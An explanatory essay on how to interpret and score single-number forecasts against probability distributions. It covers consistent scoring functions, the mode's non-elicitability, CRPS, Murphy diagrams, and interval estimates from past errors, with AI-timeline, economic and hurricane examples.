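# Evaluating forecasts that give a single number instead of a distribution

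## What a single-number forecast says and what it leaves out

A point forecast states one value for an unknown quantity, such as inflation of 2.1% next year, 40,000 units sold by June, or human-level AI in 2030, and attaches no probabilities to it. A predictive distribution assigns a probability to every range of possible outcomes, so a reader can look up the chance of inflation above 3%, or of human-level AI before 2028. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) describes a broad consensus across disciplines, developed over about two decades, that forecasts should be probability distributions.

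Point forecasts are still used in almost every field. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, attributes this to decision making, market mechanisms, reporting requirements, communication and tradition. Some of these are good reasons. A shop has to order a definite number of coats, a budget line holds one figure, and a headline has room for a date but not a curve. Others are closer to habit. The economist Charles Manski, writing on the policy site VoxEU, retells a story in which President Lyndon B. Johnson answers an economist's range with "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Manski adds that many consultants believe policymakers are either unwilling or unable to deal with a range.

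Anyone who reduces a distribution to one number has to choose which summary of it to report, and readers seldom learn which summary was chosen.

### The basic terms

Suppose a builder starts a house extension in the autumn and tells the owner it will be finished in March. That is a point forecast. When the owner asks for more detail, the builder gives a 10% chance of finishing by the end of February, 50% by the end of April and 90% by the end of September. Each of these is a cumulative probability, the chance that the event has happened by a given date. Conversely, a quantile is the value below which a stated share of the probability lies. The builder's 10% quantile is the end of February and the 90% quantile is the end of September. The period between them is the 80% interval, and the builder should expect to finish outside it one time in five.

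The median is the 50% quantile, here the end of April, and the builder is equally likely to finish before or after it. The mode is the most likely value. For this builder it could well be March, although the job will probably run past March. The mean is the average of the possible dates, each weighted by its probability. A 5% chance that the firm goes bankrupt and the work takes two extra years makes the mean more than a month later but barely changes the median.

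Resolution means settling a forecast question by an observed outcome, under criteria fixed in advance. "Finished" might mean the day the builders leave or the day an inspector signs the certificate, which can be weeks apart. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies over many forecasts. If the builder gives a date with a 50% chance of completion for each of a hundred extensions, and finishes about fifty by those dates, the forecasts are well calibrated. A single extension can't show whether they are. If the builder only answers "March", without a probability, there is no stated probability to compare with the observed frequency.

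### One belief, three headlines

Suppose a forecaster is asked how many years will pass before some event first happens. Her belief is a lognormal distribution with a median of 6 years and a log standard deviation of 1, which means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. One standard deviation corresponds to multiplying or dividing the median by $e$, about 2.72, so roughly two-thirds of her probability lies between 2.2 and 16.3 years.

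Write $m$ for the median and $\sigma$ for the log standard deviation. The chance of arrival within $t$ years is $\Phi(\ln(t/m)/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. The other summaries follow from textbook formulas:

- mode: $m\,e^{-\sigma^2} = 6/e \approx 2.2$ years
- mean: $m\,e^{\sigma^2/2} = 6 \times 1.65 \approx 9.9$ years
- 10% and 90% quantiles: $m\,e^{\pm 1.28\,\sigma} \approx 1.7$ and $21.6$ years

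A newspaper could defensibly report this belief as "about two years away" (the mode), "six years away" (the median) or "ten years away" (the mean). The mode is the most likely moment for the event, but the forecaster gives only a 16% chance that it will have happened by then, compared with 50% by the median and 69% by the mean.

The more uncertain the forecaster is, the wider the gap between the possible headline numbers, and the more it matters which one she reports. With a log standard deviation of 0.25 instead of 1, the mode would be 5.6 years and the mean 6.2, so the choice would matter little.

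Beliefs about when advanced AI will arrive can be lopsided. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord discusses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's distribution peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. If a forecaster with this distribution said only "4 years", Ord thinks almost everyone would take it to mean something like three to five.

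Forecasters differ in which summary of their distribution they report. The European Central Bank regularly surveys professional forecasters but does not tell them which summary to give. When it asked what their point forecasts referred to, 46% of respondents named the mean, 23% the mode and 20% the median (ECB, 2024). In 2008, 75% had named the mean. Only 41 institutions took part, so a few answers can shift these percentages, but the responses show fairly clearly that even specialists filling in the same form do not all report the same summary.

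This may do little harm in short-range economic forecasting. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters*, used a similar American survey, in which respondents give both a number and a set of probabilities for growth and inflation. Most of the numbers were close to the centre of the same person's distribution. The rest tended to give a more favourable view of the economy than the forecaster's own mean, median or mode.

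### Why dates of first arrival have a long late tail

A distribution is skewed to the right when its long tail is on the high side, which for a date means the late side. Forecasts of when something will first happen usually have this shape, because the event cannot happen before today but has no latest possible date.

Arithmetic also skews waiting times towards long delays. A waiting time is roughly the work remaining divided by the pace of work. If the expected pace gives a wait of 6 years, working twice as fast shortens it by 3 years, while working half as fast lengthens it by 6. When several uncertain factors multiply, their logarithms add, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve, which is the usual argument for using a lognormal distribution. Work that has to go through a series of steps is skewed the same way, because good luck on a step can save at most the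 length of that step, while bad luck can stall it indefinitely.

None of this is a law. A company that must ship a product before a legal deadline may well finish just ahead of it, and the tail then lies on the early side. But for open-ended technological firsts the right skew is a sensible default, and forecasters who disagree about nearly everything else seem to share it. Ord compares forecasts that Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil made in 2023 for AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and finds one shape stretched to different widths around very different medians. (That is agreement among forecasters, of course. It doesn't tell us that the shape is right.)

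### A chance that it never happens

The lognormal implicitly assumes that the event will eventually happen. If the forecaster instead gives a 10% chance that it never does, and keeps her old distribution for the other 90%, the chance that it happens within $t$ years becomes $0.9 \times \Phi(\ln(t/6))$. This chance reaches 50% when the lognormal part reaches 55.6%, at 6.9 years.

| Summary | Arrival certain | 10% chance of never |
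|---|---|---|
| Mode | 2.2 years | 2.2 years |
| Median | 6.0 years | 6.9 years |
| Mean | 9.9 years | infinite |
| 80% interval | 1.7 to 21.6 years | 1.8 years to no upper limit |

Adding a 10% chance that the event never happens makes the mean wait infinite. The 80% interval no longer has an upper end, because the cumulative probability approaches 90% but never reaches it. The median moves by less than a year, too little for a reader of the headline to notice, and the peak of the curve does not move at all. Yet "never" is now more likely than any single twelve-month period, the most likely of which has a probability of just under 10%.

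A forecaster can still give 9.9 years as her mean "if it happens at all". That is legitimate, but it is a different claim from an unconditional mean, and people who repeat it tend to leave out the condition. If she put the chance that it never happens above 50%, she would have no finite median either, and any date she gave would have to be conditional.

### What kind of number is it?

So far there has been a distribution behind the number. Often there isn't, or it belongs to a model and not to a person. One question goes a long way towards sorting this out: *what probability do you give to the event having happened by that date?*

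If the number summarises a worked-out distribution, the forecaster can say at once how likely the event is to happen by that date. An answer of 50% identifies the number as the median, and in the running example 16% would identify it as the mode. The natural follow-up is to ask for her 10% and 90% dates and the chance that the event never happens, which together recover most of what the number left out. Her choice of number may also have depended on how she expects to be judged, since a squared-error penalty favours reporting the mean and an absolute-error penalty favours the median.

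A number from a model may be the forecaster's own forecast or only what the model gives under certain settings. After newspapers mixed up the two, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* distinguished the group members' all-things-considered forecasts from the outputs of their timelines model. In January 2026, the median forecast of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the group's *AI 2027*, was about a year and a half later than the model's output for AI that automates coding. For AI that matches top experts, his median was about a year and a half earlier than the model's output, because he thought the model's progress between the two milestones was too slow.

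A single model can produce more than one single-number forecast. The AI Futures Project notes that setting every parameter to its median can give a noticeably different date from the median of many simulated runs. Suppose a project has two independent stages in sequence, each lognormal with a median of 3 years and a log standard deviation of 1. Setting both stages to their medians gives 6 years, but the median total across many simulated runs is about 7.3 years, because a bad overrun in one stage adds more time than the other can save by finishing early. Anyone quoting a model should therefore say whether the date comes from one run or from many.

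Some single-number forecasts are plain guesses with no distribution behind them. The forecaster thinks "around 2035" but has never considered the odds by 2030 or by 2060. When asked for 10% and 90% dates, the forecaster can usually give some, but is then making up a distribution on the spot to fit the original number. Professionals may do something similar. In the ECB's survey, about 40% of point forecasts were essentially judgement, against more than 75% of probability distributions, and only two respondents routinely checked how accurate their distributions had been. A useful test is to ask how the forecaster arrived at the spread and what evidence would have narrowed it. If the forecaster can't answer, the interval is also a guess and deserves no more weight than the original number.

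Last, the number may not be a forecast. The builder may have said "March" to win the contract. *Forecasting, planning and goals*, from OTexts' online forecasting textbook, says that businesses frequently confuse forecasts, which predict as accurately as possible from all the information available, with goals, which are what someone would like to happen. Offering an even bet separates the two fairly well. A manager who announces a June launch but would happily bet on September has stated a goal.

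Scenario dates are harder to interpret because they are close to what their authors really believe. A scenario has to put its events in some year, and its authors choose one that makes a plausible story. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that a detailed story is worth working through even when it is unlikely. The year in *AI 2027* was close to its authors' most likely year. It was also close to Kokotajlo's median when writing began, but not by the time of publication. Ord complains that many media outlets nevertheless reported it as a sharp prediction. A scenario's author can be asked how likely events are to move at least as fast as they do in the story, and can consistently give an answer well under 50%.

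## Scoring a point forecast against the outcome

Once the outcome is in, the obvious way to judge a point forecast is to measure how far off it was. To compare forecasters, an evaluator does this for many forecasts and averages the results. The rule that turns a forecast $x$ and an outcome $y$ into a penalty is a scoring function, $S(x,y)$, and lower is better. Four are in common use:

- squared error: $(x-y)^2$
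- absolute error: $|x-y|$
- absolute percentage error: $|x-y|/y$
- relative error: $|x-y|/x$

Evaluators often choose among these scores by habit or report several at once, as though a good forecaster would do well on all of them. Gneiting showed with a simulation that this can produce seriously misleading evaluations.

### How the choice of score changes the winner

The simulation produces a very volatile daily asset price. Each day's price is the square of a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero, whose variance drifts from day to day. Three forecasters predict the next day's price. The statistician knows the process and the current variance and reports the true mean. The optimist always predicts 5, and the pessimist always predicts 0.05. Gneiting scored 100,000 forecasts from each, then added Mr. Bayes, who has the statistician's knowledge but also learns the scoring function in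 advance and picks the best number for it.

| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Excluding Mr. Bayes, the statistician scores best only on squared error. The pessimist, who uses no information, beats her narrowly on absolute error and by a wide margin on percentage error, and the optimist beats her on relative error.

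She loses on absolute error because she forecasts the mean, and the price is usually well below it. The price falls below her forecast on about two days in three, while a few very high prices pull the mean up. Mr. Bayes instead forecasts the median, which is 0.455 times the day's variance, and has the lowest absolute error of all the forecasters. For percentage error, he forecasts a price of practically zero every day. This forecast is wrong by 100% every day, but it still easily beats the others.

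### Announce the score or name the feature

Gneiting concludes that a point forecast can be scored fairly in either of two ways. The evaluator can announce the scoring function in advance, so that the forecaster can work out the best number to report. Or the evaluator can ask for a specific feature of the forecaster's distribution, such as the mean or the 90% quantile, and use a score that suits that feature. He writes that asking for "some" forecast and applying "some" score is "not a meaningful endeavor".

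Taggart (2021), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, describes how the Australian Bureau of Meteorology asked its forecasters for each day's maximum temperature with no policy on which feature of the distribution to report or which penalty to minimise. A team there later looked for a score that matched what the public seemed to mind. The team preferred five days with an error of 1°C to four perfect days and one error of 4°C, and it preferred errors of 9°C and 0°C to errors of 8°C and 4°C. Mean absolute error reverses the first preference (1.0 against 0.8), and mean squared error reverses the second (40.5 against 40). The team chose Huber loss, which squares errors up to a chosen size, here 3°C, and grows linearly beyond it. The best forecast under this score lies between the median and the mean.

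The idea of a score that suits a feature has an exact definition. Let $F$ be the forecaster's distribution, $Y$ an outcome drawn from it, and $T(F)$ the requested feature. The scoring function $S$ is consistent for $T$ if

$$E_F[S(t,Y)] \le E_F[S(x,Y)]$$

for every distribution $F$ in the class under discussion, every $t$ that is a value of $T(F)$, and every alternative report $x$. It is strictly consistent if the two sides are equal only when $x$ is also a value of $T(F)$. (The median, for example, can have several values if the distribution has a gap in the middle.) A feature is elicitable if at least one strictly consistent scoring function exists for it. The expectation is the forecaster's own, so consistency removes the incentive to shade the number. It does nothing for a forecaster whose beliefs are poor.

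Some familiar features of a distribution, such as the variance, are not elicitable. If one person is certain that a wait will last 2 years and another is certain that it will last 10, both of their distributions have zero variance. Under a strictly consistent score, reporting zero would therefore minimise the expected penalty for each belief. It would also minimise the expected penalty for a 50:50 mixture of the two, because that penalty is the average of the other two. But the mixture has a variance of 16, so a strictly consistent score would have to be minimised by reporting 16 instead. In practice, the variance can be calculated from the mean of $Y$ and the mean of $Y^2$, which are both elicitable.

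### Squared error rewards the mean, absolute error the median

For squared error, the expected penalty splits into two parts:

$$E[(x-Y)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + (x - E[Y])^2$$

The forecaster has no control over the first part. The second is zero when she reports the mean and positive otherwise.

Under absolute error, moving the reported date $x$ slightly later increases the error if the event comes before $x$, which has probability $F(x)$, and reduces it by the same amount if the event comes after $x$, which has probability $1-F(x)$. The expected error therefore changes at the rate $F(x)-(1-F(x)) = 2F(x)-1$, which is negative below the median, zero at the median and positive above it.

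The forecaster from the running example, whose waiting time is lognormal with a median of 6 years and a log standard deviation of 1, can work out what each possible headline would cost her on average if her beliefs are right:

| Number reported | Absolute error (years) | Squared error (years²) | Absolute percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 years (mode) | 7.94 | 227 | 68% |
| 6.0 years (median) | 6.75 | 183 | 113% |
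| 9.9 years (mean) | 7.58 | 168 | 197% |

All three rows describe the same belief, so an evaluator who doesn't know which summary she reported could easily mistake the choice of summary for a difference in skill.

Squared error is one of many consistent scores for the mean, and absolute error is one of many for the median. Under mild conditions, a scoring function is consistent for the mean exactly when it has the form $\phi(y)-\phi(x)-\phi'(x)(y-x)$ with $\phi$ convex. Squared error is the case $\phi(x)=x^2$. For the median, the consistent scores are, up to a constant factor, $|g(x)-g(y)|$ with $g$ any function that never decreases. The freedom to choose $g$ is useful for dates. If the forecaster gives a 10% chance that the event never happens, her expected absolute error is infinite whatever she reports, so it can't be used to compare reports. An evaluator can let $g$ stop rising at 50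 years, so that every longer wait, including "never", counts as 50. Her best report is then her median of 6.9 years.

### Percentage error pays for low numbers

Businesses like percentage errors because they can be compared across products that sell in very different quantities. Gneiting cites three surveys of organisations, published between 1995 and 2007, in which between 44% and 52% of respondents used absolute percentage error.

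The incentive it creates follows from rewriting the expected penalty:

$$E\left[\frac{|x-Y|}{Y}\right] = \int_0^\infty |x-y|\,\frac{f(y)}{y}\,dy$$

This is the expected absolute error under a density proportional to $f(y)/y$. By the argument above, the best report is the median of that density. Dividing by $y$ gives more weight to small outcomes, so this median is lower than the median of $f$.

For a lognormal belief, the division shifts the bell curve for the logarithm down by $\sigma^2$, and the best report becomes $m\,e^{-\sigma^2} = 6/e \approx 2.2$ years. This equals the mode, but only because the belief is lognormal. A forecaster who believes the wait is equally likely to be shorter or longer than 6 years, and who knows she will be scored by percentage error, should say "about two years". This lowers her expected penalty from 113%, which she would get by reporting 6 years, to 68%.

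This bias arises because the error can't exceed 100% when the forecast is too low, but has no limit when the forecast is too high. A forecast of 6 years has an error of 500% if the event comes after 1 year, but only 80% if it comes after 30. Relative error divides by the forecast instead of the outcome and has the opposite bias, so the best report here would be 16.3 years.

For dates, the percentage error also depends on where the counting starts. Dividing by the calendar year would make almost any forecast look very accurate. If the forecast is "2032" and the event happens in 2040, the error is 0.4% of the calendar year, but it is half of the wait if the forecast was made in 2024.

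Using several scores at once doesn't solve this problem. Gneiting cites the US Census Bureau's plans to judge population estimates against the 2010 census by root mean squared error and mean absolute percentage error, among other measures. These two measures reward different features, so no single set of estimates can be designed to minimise both.

### Why a "most likely year" is hard to score

Someone who publishes a most likely year is reporting the mode. An evaluator who treats the years as separate categories can score it with a penalty of 0 for the right year and 1 for any other. This zero-one score is strictly consistent for the mode of a discrete distribution, but it is very coarse because it penalizes a miss of one year as much as a miss of thirty. In the running example, the best twelve-month window runs from about 1.8 to 2.8 years and has an 11% chance, so the forecaster expects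 to miss about eight times out of nine.

On a continuous time scale the chance of an exact hit is zero, so the evaluator needs a tolerance. If any forecast within $c$ years of the outcome counts as correct, the best report is the midpoint of the interval of length $2c$ that holds the most probability. For the forecaster in the running example, the best report is 2.3 years with a tolerance of six months, 3.3 years with a tolerance of two and a half years, and 5.5 years with a tolerance of five. The tolerance can also be a ratio. Gneiting cites medical statisticians who would accept a predicted survival time of two months if the patient survived between one and four months. Under that factor-of-two rule her best report is exactly 6 years, because the logarithm of her waiting time is symmetric around the logarithm of 6. So the "most likely" waiting time can be anywhere from 2.3 to 6 years, depending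 on what the evaluator counts as close.

Heinrich (2014) proved in *The mode functional is not elicitable* that, for continuous outcomes, no penalty can reward forecasting the mode itself, with no tolerance. Gneiting had left this question open. The proof uses distributions with a tall, extremely thin spike that holds almost no probability. The spike is the mode, but no number of observations can rule out such a spike where no data point has yet appeared.

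Real beliefs seldom contain such spikes, and Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, concede that the practical relevance of the original proof is questionable. They prove the same result for continuous densities with a single peak. If a belief is almost flat between 2 and 10 years, with a slight bump at 3, a strictly consistent score must give "3" a lower expected penalty than "9". If the bump is at 9 instead, the order must reverse. Both densities can be arbitrarily close to flat, so in the limit "3" and "9" must have the same expected penalty under the flat density. Repeating the argument for other intervals shows that the penalty cannot depend on the report at all, which contradicts strict consistency.

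The indirect method that works for the variance does not work for the mode either. Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, show that one cannot recover the mode from a small set of other features if each is identifiable, meaning that an equation in expected values determines it.

No average error can fairly rank a record of most-likely-year forecasts. Critics will usually score the record by absolute error, and the forecaster in the running example will then average an error of 7.94 years if she honestly reports the mode, instead of 6.75. She can avoid this penalty by stating a tolerance in advance, or by adding the probability that the event will have happened by the end of the year she names, which can be scored as a yes-or-no forecast.

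### Scoring a distribution and a point on the same scale

A score for distributions is proper if a forecaster minimises her expected penalty by reporting the distribution she believes. Gneiting names two leading examples, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) and the logarithmic score, but only the CRPS can also score a single-number forecast.

Let $X$ and $X'$ be two independent draws from the forecast distribution. Then

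$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = E|X-y| - \tfrac12 E|X-X'|$$

The first term is the average distance from the forecast's draws to the outcome. The second gives some credit for spread; without it, a forecaster would do best to put all her probability on the median. If the forecast is a single point $x$, every draw equals $x$, so the second term is zero and the score is $|x-y|$, the absolute error. An evaluator can therefore compare a distribution with a point forecast directly, in years.

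Ehm and colleagues give the CRPS in another form, $\int (F(\theta)-\mathbf{1}(\theta\ge y))^2\,d\theta$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The two forms agree because $E|X-y|$ is the integral of $F(\theta)$ below $y$ plus the integral of $1-F(\theta)$ above it, and $\tfrac12E|X-X'|$ is the integral of $F(\theta)(1-F(\theta))$ over all $\theta$. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the integral of $F(\theta)^2$ below the outcome and $(1-F(\theta))^2$ above it. Each integrand is the squared error of a probability forecast for "it will have happened by $\theta$", so the CRPS adds up the squared errors on all such yes-or-no questions.

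In the running example, if the forecaster's beliefs are right, the outcome behaves like one more draw from her distribution. Her expected penalty is then $E|X-X'| - \tfrac12E|X-X'| = \tfrac12E|X-X'|$. For a lognormal this equals the mean times $2\Phi(\sigma/\sqrt2)-1$:

$$9.89 \times 0.5205 \approx 5.15 \text{ years}$$

Her median is the best single number to publish, with an expected penalty of 6.75 years. Publishing only the median instead of her full distribution raises her expected penalty by 1.6 years, and publishing only the mode raises it by 2.8 years.

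These are averages, and on a single outcome the point forecast can score better than the distribution. If the event comes after exactly 6 years, the point forecast gets a perfect score of 0 and the distribution gets 1.6.

| Event happens after | Penalty for the point at 6 years | Penalty for the full distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| 6 years | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| 20 years | 14.0 | 8.7 |

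The point forecast scores better if the event happens between about 4.1 and 7.8 years, which has a 25% chance by her own beliefs. So about one time in four, it will look like the better forecast even though it leaves out information she had.

The logarithmic score is $-\ln f(y)$, where $f(y)$ is the density the forecast gave to the actual outcome. A point forecast has no density to put into this formula. If an evaluator reads "2032" as a probability of 1 for that year, every other year gets a probability of 0. The penalty is then zero if the event happens in 2032 and infinite otherwise, so a single miss would make the forecaster's average score infinite, however well their other forecasts scored.

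An evaluator can rescue the forecast by adding a spread, for example a bell curve with standard deviation $s$ around the stated number. The penalty becomes

$$\frac{(x-y)^2}{2s^2} + \ln\left(s\sqrt{2\pi}\right)$$

This is squared error again, rescaled and shifted by amounts that depend on $s$. But the evaluator chose $s$, so the score partly measures the evaluator's guess about the forecaster's uncertainty.

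### Scoring other quantiles

A forecaster can also publish a number that isn't meant to be central, such as a date by which she thinks there is only a 10% chance of arrival. The standard score for the quantile at level $\alpha$ charges different rates on the two sides:

$$S_\alpha(x,y) = \begin{cases} \alpha\,(y-x) & \text{if } y \ge x \\ (1-\alpha)\,(x-y) & \text{if } y < x \end{cases}$$

Moving the report later changes the expected penalty at the rate $F(x)-\alpha$, so the best report is the point where the cumulative probability equals $\alpha$. For the 10% quantile, the penalty is 0.1 for each year the event comes after the reported date and 0.9 for each year it comes before. The larger penalty for early events is appropriate because the event should rarely precede the reported date. At $\alpha=0.5$ the two rates are equal and the score is half the absolute error. Averaging the quantile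 scores over all levels and doubling the result gives the CRPS.

Two quantiles make an interval. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, discuss a score due to Robert Winkler. For an 80% interval, the score is a penalty equal to the interval's width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. The forecaster in the running example gives an interval about 20 years wide, from 1.7 to 21.6 years. Her penalty is about 20 if the event happens at 6 years and about 54 if it happens at 25. A narrower interval would reduce her penalty whenever it contained the outcome, but it would miss more often.

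The 80% interval has to run from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile. Brehmer and Gneiting prove that the shortest interval with 80% coverage is not elicitable for the kinds of distribution that matter in practice. A forecaster who states her 10%, 50% and 90% dates can have all three scored without giving a full distribution.

### When two fair scores disagree

Naming the feature narrows the choice of score but doesn't settle it. Suppose an event happens after 9 years, and two forecasters had given medians of 6 and 13. By absolute error, the first did better, missing by 3 years rather than 4. If an evaluator instead takes $g$ to be the logarithm and compares ratios, the second did better, missing by a factor of 1.44 rather than 1.50. Both scores are consistent for the median. Ehm and colleagues quote the econometrician Andrew Patton, who argues for this reason that whoever commissions forecasts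 should announce one specific scoring function. They agree that this is best where it is possible. Often it isn't, as with a national weather service, which has many kinds of users with different costs.

For those cases, Ehm and colleagues devised a diagram that compares forecasts under all consistent scores at once. It uses elementary scores, each tied to a threshold $\theta$. For the median, an elementary score gives a fixed penalty if the forecast was wrong about whether it would take longer than $\theta$ years. In the example, the forecaster who said 6 years was wrong for thresholds between 6 and 9, and the one who said 13 was wrong for thresholds between 9 and 13. Ehm and colleagues prove that every consistent score for the median is a weighted sum of these elementary scores. Absolute error weights all thresholds equally, while absolute error on a log scale gives more weight to the short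 ones. Consistent scores for other quantiles and for the mean are also weighted sums of elementary scores, but for the mean the penalty for a wrong answer grows with the distance between the outcome and the threshold.

A Murphy diagram, named after the meteorologist Allan Murphy, plots each forecaster's average elementary score against the threshold. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster does at least as well under every consistent score. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the choice of score. For a finite set of forecasts, it is enough to compare the curves at the forecasts and the outcomes (for the mean, also just to the left of each forecast).

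Ehm and colleagues applied this to two American surveys of expected inflation over 129 quarters from 1982 to 2014. The curves cross, with the professional forecasters doing better at low thresholds and the Michigan survey of consumers at high ones, possibly because consumers predicted the high inflation before 1992 more closely. The gap was within the margin of error at every threshold, so neither group had a clear advantage. In a second comparison, over 186 quarters, professionals' probabilities of a recession in the current quarter scored lower at every threshold than those from a statistical model based on interest rates. The professionals' lead was clear only at low thresholds, and they had the benefit of news from within the quarter.

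When two forecasters have similar skill, one rarely beats the other under every score. In an artificial data set of ten forecasters and 21 yes-or-no events, built to resemble a real forecasting tournament, only three of the 45 pairs had such a winner.

### When plain error measures are enough

Much of the trouble in this section comes from wide, lopsided distributions and from not saying which feature of the distribution to report. When neither problem is present, average error is a good measure. If a distribution is symmetric with a single peak, its mean, median and mode coincide, and the same number minimizes expected squared and absolute error. When the spread is small, percentage error pulls the best report only slightly away from the median. If the log standard deviation in the running example were 0.25 instead of 1, the forecaster's best report under percentage error would be 5.6 years,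 against a median of 6.

Plain measures also have advantages. A mean absolute error of 1.4°C needs no explanation, and an evaluator can compute it even for forecasters who never had a distribution in mind. If forecasts cover quantities of different sizes, the evaluator can divide a forecaster's total absolute error by that of a simple benchmark on the same cases. This ratio has no units, and a forecaster still expects the best score from giving the median, because the forecaster cannot influence the benchmark. Gneiting says an evaluator can also report several measures, as long as each is consistent for the feature forecasters were asked to give.

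Plain measures need a large number of comparable cases. Ehm and colleagues compare two methods of forecasting wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm in the Pacific Northwest, with 5,136 hourly forecasts of the 90% quantile from each. The wind stayed below the forecast 89.7% of the time for the first method and 90.9% for the second, both close to the 90% target, and the first method's forecasts were lower on average (9.2 metres per second against 9.7). With that many outcomes and an agreed quantile, an average quantile score can rank the two methods from their point forecasts alone.

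## Estimating the uncertainty that was not stated

Readers of a single-number forecast can seldom question the forecaster, though some forecasters will give probabilities if asked. Otherwise, readers have to estimate the uncertainty themselves, and they can do this by measuring the errors of earlier forecasts of the same kind. If neither probabilities nor past errors are available, they often look at how much different forecasters disagree, or rerun the forecaster's calculation under other assumptions. These methods can give very different spreads for the same forecast.

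### Borrowing the errors of earlier forecasts

Suppose someone forecasts inflation of 2% next year, and a reader finds twenty earlier one-year forecasts of inflation. The reader subtracts each forecast from its outcome and ranks the errors from lowest to highest. *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (Reifschneider and Tulip, 2017) reports that the Reserve Bank of Australia uses the range from the 4th to the 17th error as a 70% interval. If the 4th error is −0.8 percentage points and the 17th is +1.1, the interval around the new forecast runs from 1.2% to 3.1%.

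Using past errors to estimate the uncertainty of a new forecast works only if future errors resemble past ones. More precisely, the new error must be equally likely to take any rank among the past errors. Twenty ranked errors leave 21 gaps, including the open-ended ones below the lowest and above the highest. Thirteen of these gaps lie between the 4th error and the 17th, so the new error falls in that range with probability 13/21, or about 62%, even though the range contains 70% of the past errors. With $n$ past errors, the chance of landing between the $j$th and the $k$th is $(k-j)/(n+1)$. An 80% interval therefore needs at least nine past errors, and with only nine it has to run from the lowest to the highest.

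For waiting times, the ratio of the actual wait to the forecast works better than the difference, because a wait can't be negative. If the middle 80% of earlier waits lasted between 0.28 and 3.6 times as long as forecast, a bare "6 years" becomes an interval of 1.7 to 21.6 years, the same as in the running example. Forecasts of events that still haven't happened have to stay in the sample, with the wait so far as a lower limit. Dropping them removes mostly long overruns and makes the upper end of the interval too low.

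Economic forecasters have enough history to do this properly. Reifschneider, of the US Federal Reserve, and Tulip, of the Reserve Bank of Australia, describe how the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee gauges its own uncertainty. Its benchmark is the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, over the previous twenty years. The calculation draws on six forecasters: the committee itself, the Federal Reserve's staff, the Congressional Budget Office, the administration and two surveys of private forecasters. It treats each forecast horizon separately, because errors grow with distance. At the longer horizons, the errors for 1996 to 2015 were about as large as the ordinary variation in the economy:

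| Quantity | RMSE at long horizons (percentage points) | Standard deviation of actual outcomes (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in real GDP | about 2 | 1.8 |
| Consumer price inflation | about 1 | 1.0 |
| Unemployment rate | about 2 | 1.8 |
| Three-month Treasury bill rate | about 2.75 | 2.2 |

If errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, about 68% of them are smaller than one RMSE, which the committee rounds to 70%. So if it forecasts 5% unemployment and 2% inflation a few years ahead, unemployment of 3% or 7%, or inflation of 1% or 3%, would not be surprising. The table also shows that the long-range forecasts explained little, if any, of the variation in outcomes.

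The six forecasters were about equally accurate. Their RMSEs typically differed by only one or two tenths of a percentage point, and chance could account for the difference in almost 90% of comparisons. Reifschneider and Tulip conclude that other forecasters' errors can stand in for the committee's own. By the same reasoning, a reader could use those errors to estimate the uncertainty of a forecast from an economist with no record, provided that the economist works from much the same data.

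Hurricane forecasters draw their uncertainty on a map. The cone on a forecast map of the United States coast encloses a series of circles along the storm's predicted path. According to the National Hurricane Center's *Definition of the NHC Track Forecast Cone*, the size of each circle is chosen so that two-thirds of the centre's official forecast errors over the previous five years fall inside it. The radii for 2026 come from errors made between 2021 and 2025:

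| Hours ahead | Atlantic radius (nautical miles) | Eastern and central Pacific radius (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25 | 25 |
| 24 | 39 | 37 |
| 48 | 62 | 56 |
| 72 | 95 | 78 |
| 120 | 200 | 138 |

The Atlantic circle has a radius of about 370 kilometres at five days, eight times its radius at twelve hours. The centre issues forecasts several times a day during a storm and soon learns where the storm went, so five years of forecasts provide plenty of errors to measure. Forecasts of technological firsts have no comparable record of errors.

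### When past errors are a poor guide

The predictability of the economy has changed more than once. The Federal Reserve staff's errors for GDP growth were about 40% smaller after 1984 than before, and forecasters' errors for growth and unemployment then rose substantially after the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. Using a twenty-year sample that contains the crisis amounts to assuming that such a crisis happens once every twenty years. If crises are rarer than that, the interval is too wide, while a sample that ends before the crisis gives an interval that is too narrow. The European Central Bank leaves out errors larger than two standard deviations. This keeps one bad year from dominating the estimate, but it also removes the large errors that a cautious reader most wants to know about.

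The Federal Reserve's committee supplements the figure from past errors with judgement. Each member says whether uncertainty about the forecast is higher than, lower than or similar to the average of the past twenty years. From October 2007 to March 2013, a large majority said growth and unemployment were more uncertain than usual. A reader who has only a single number can do something similar by starting from past errors and widening the interval for a stated reason.

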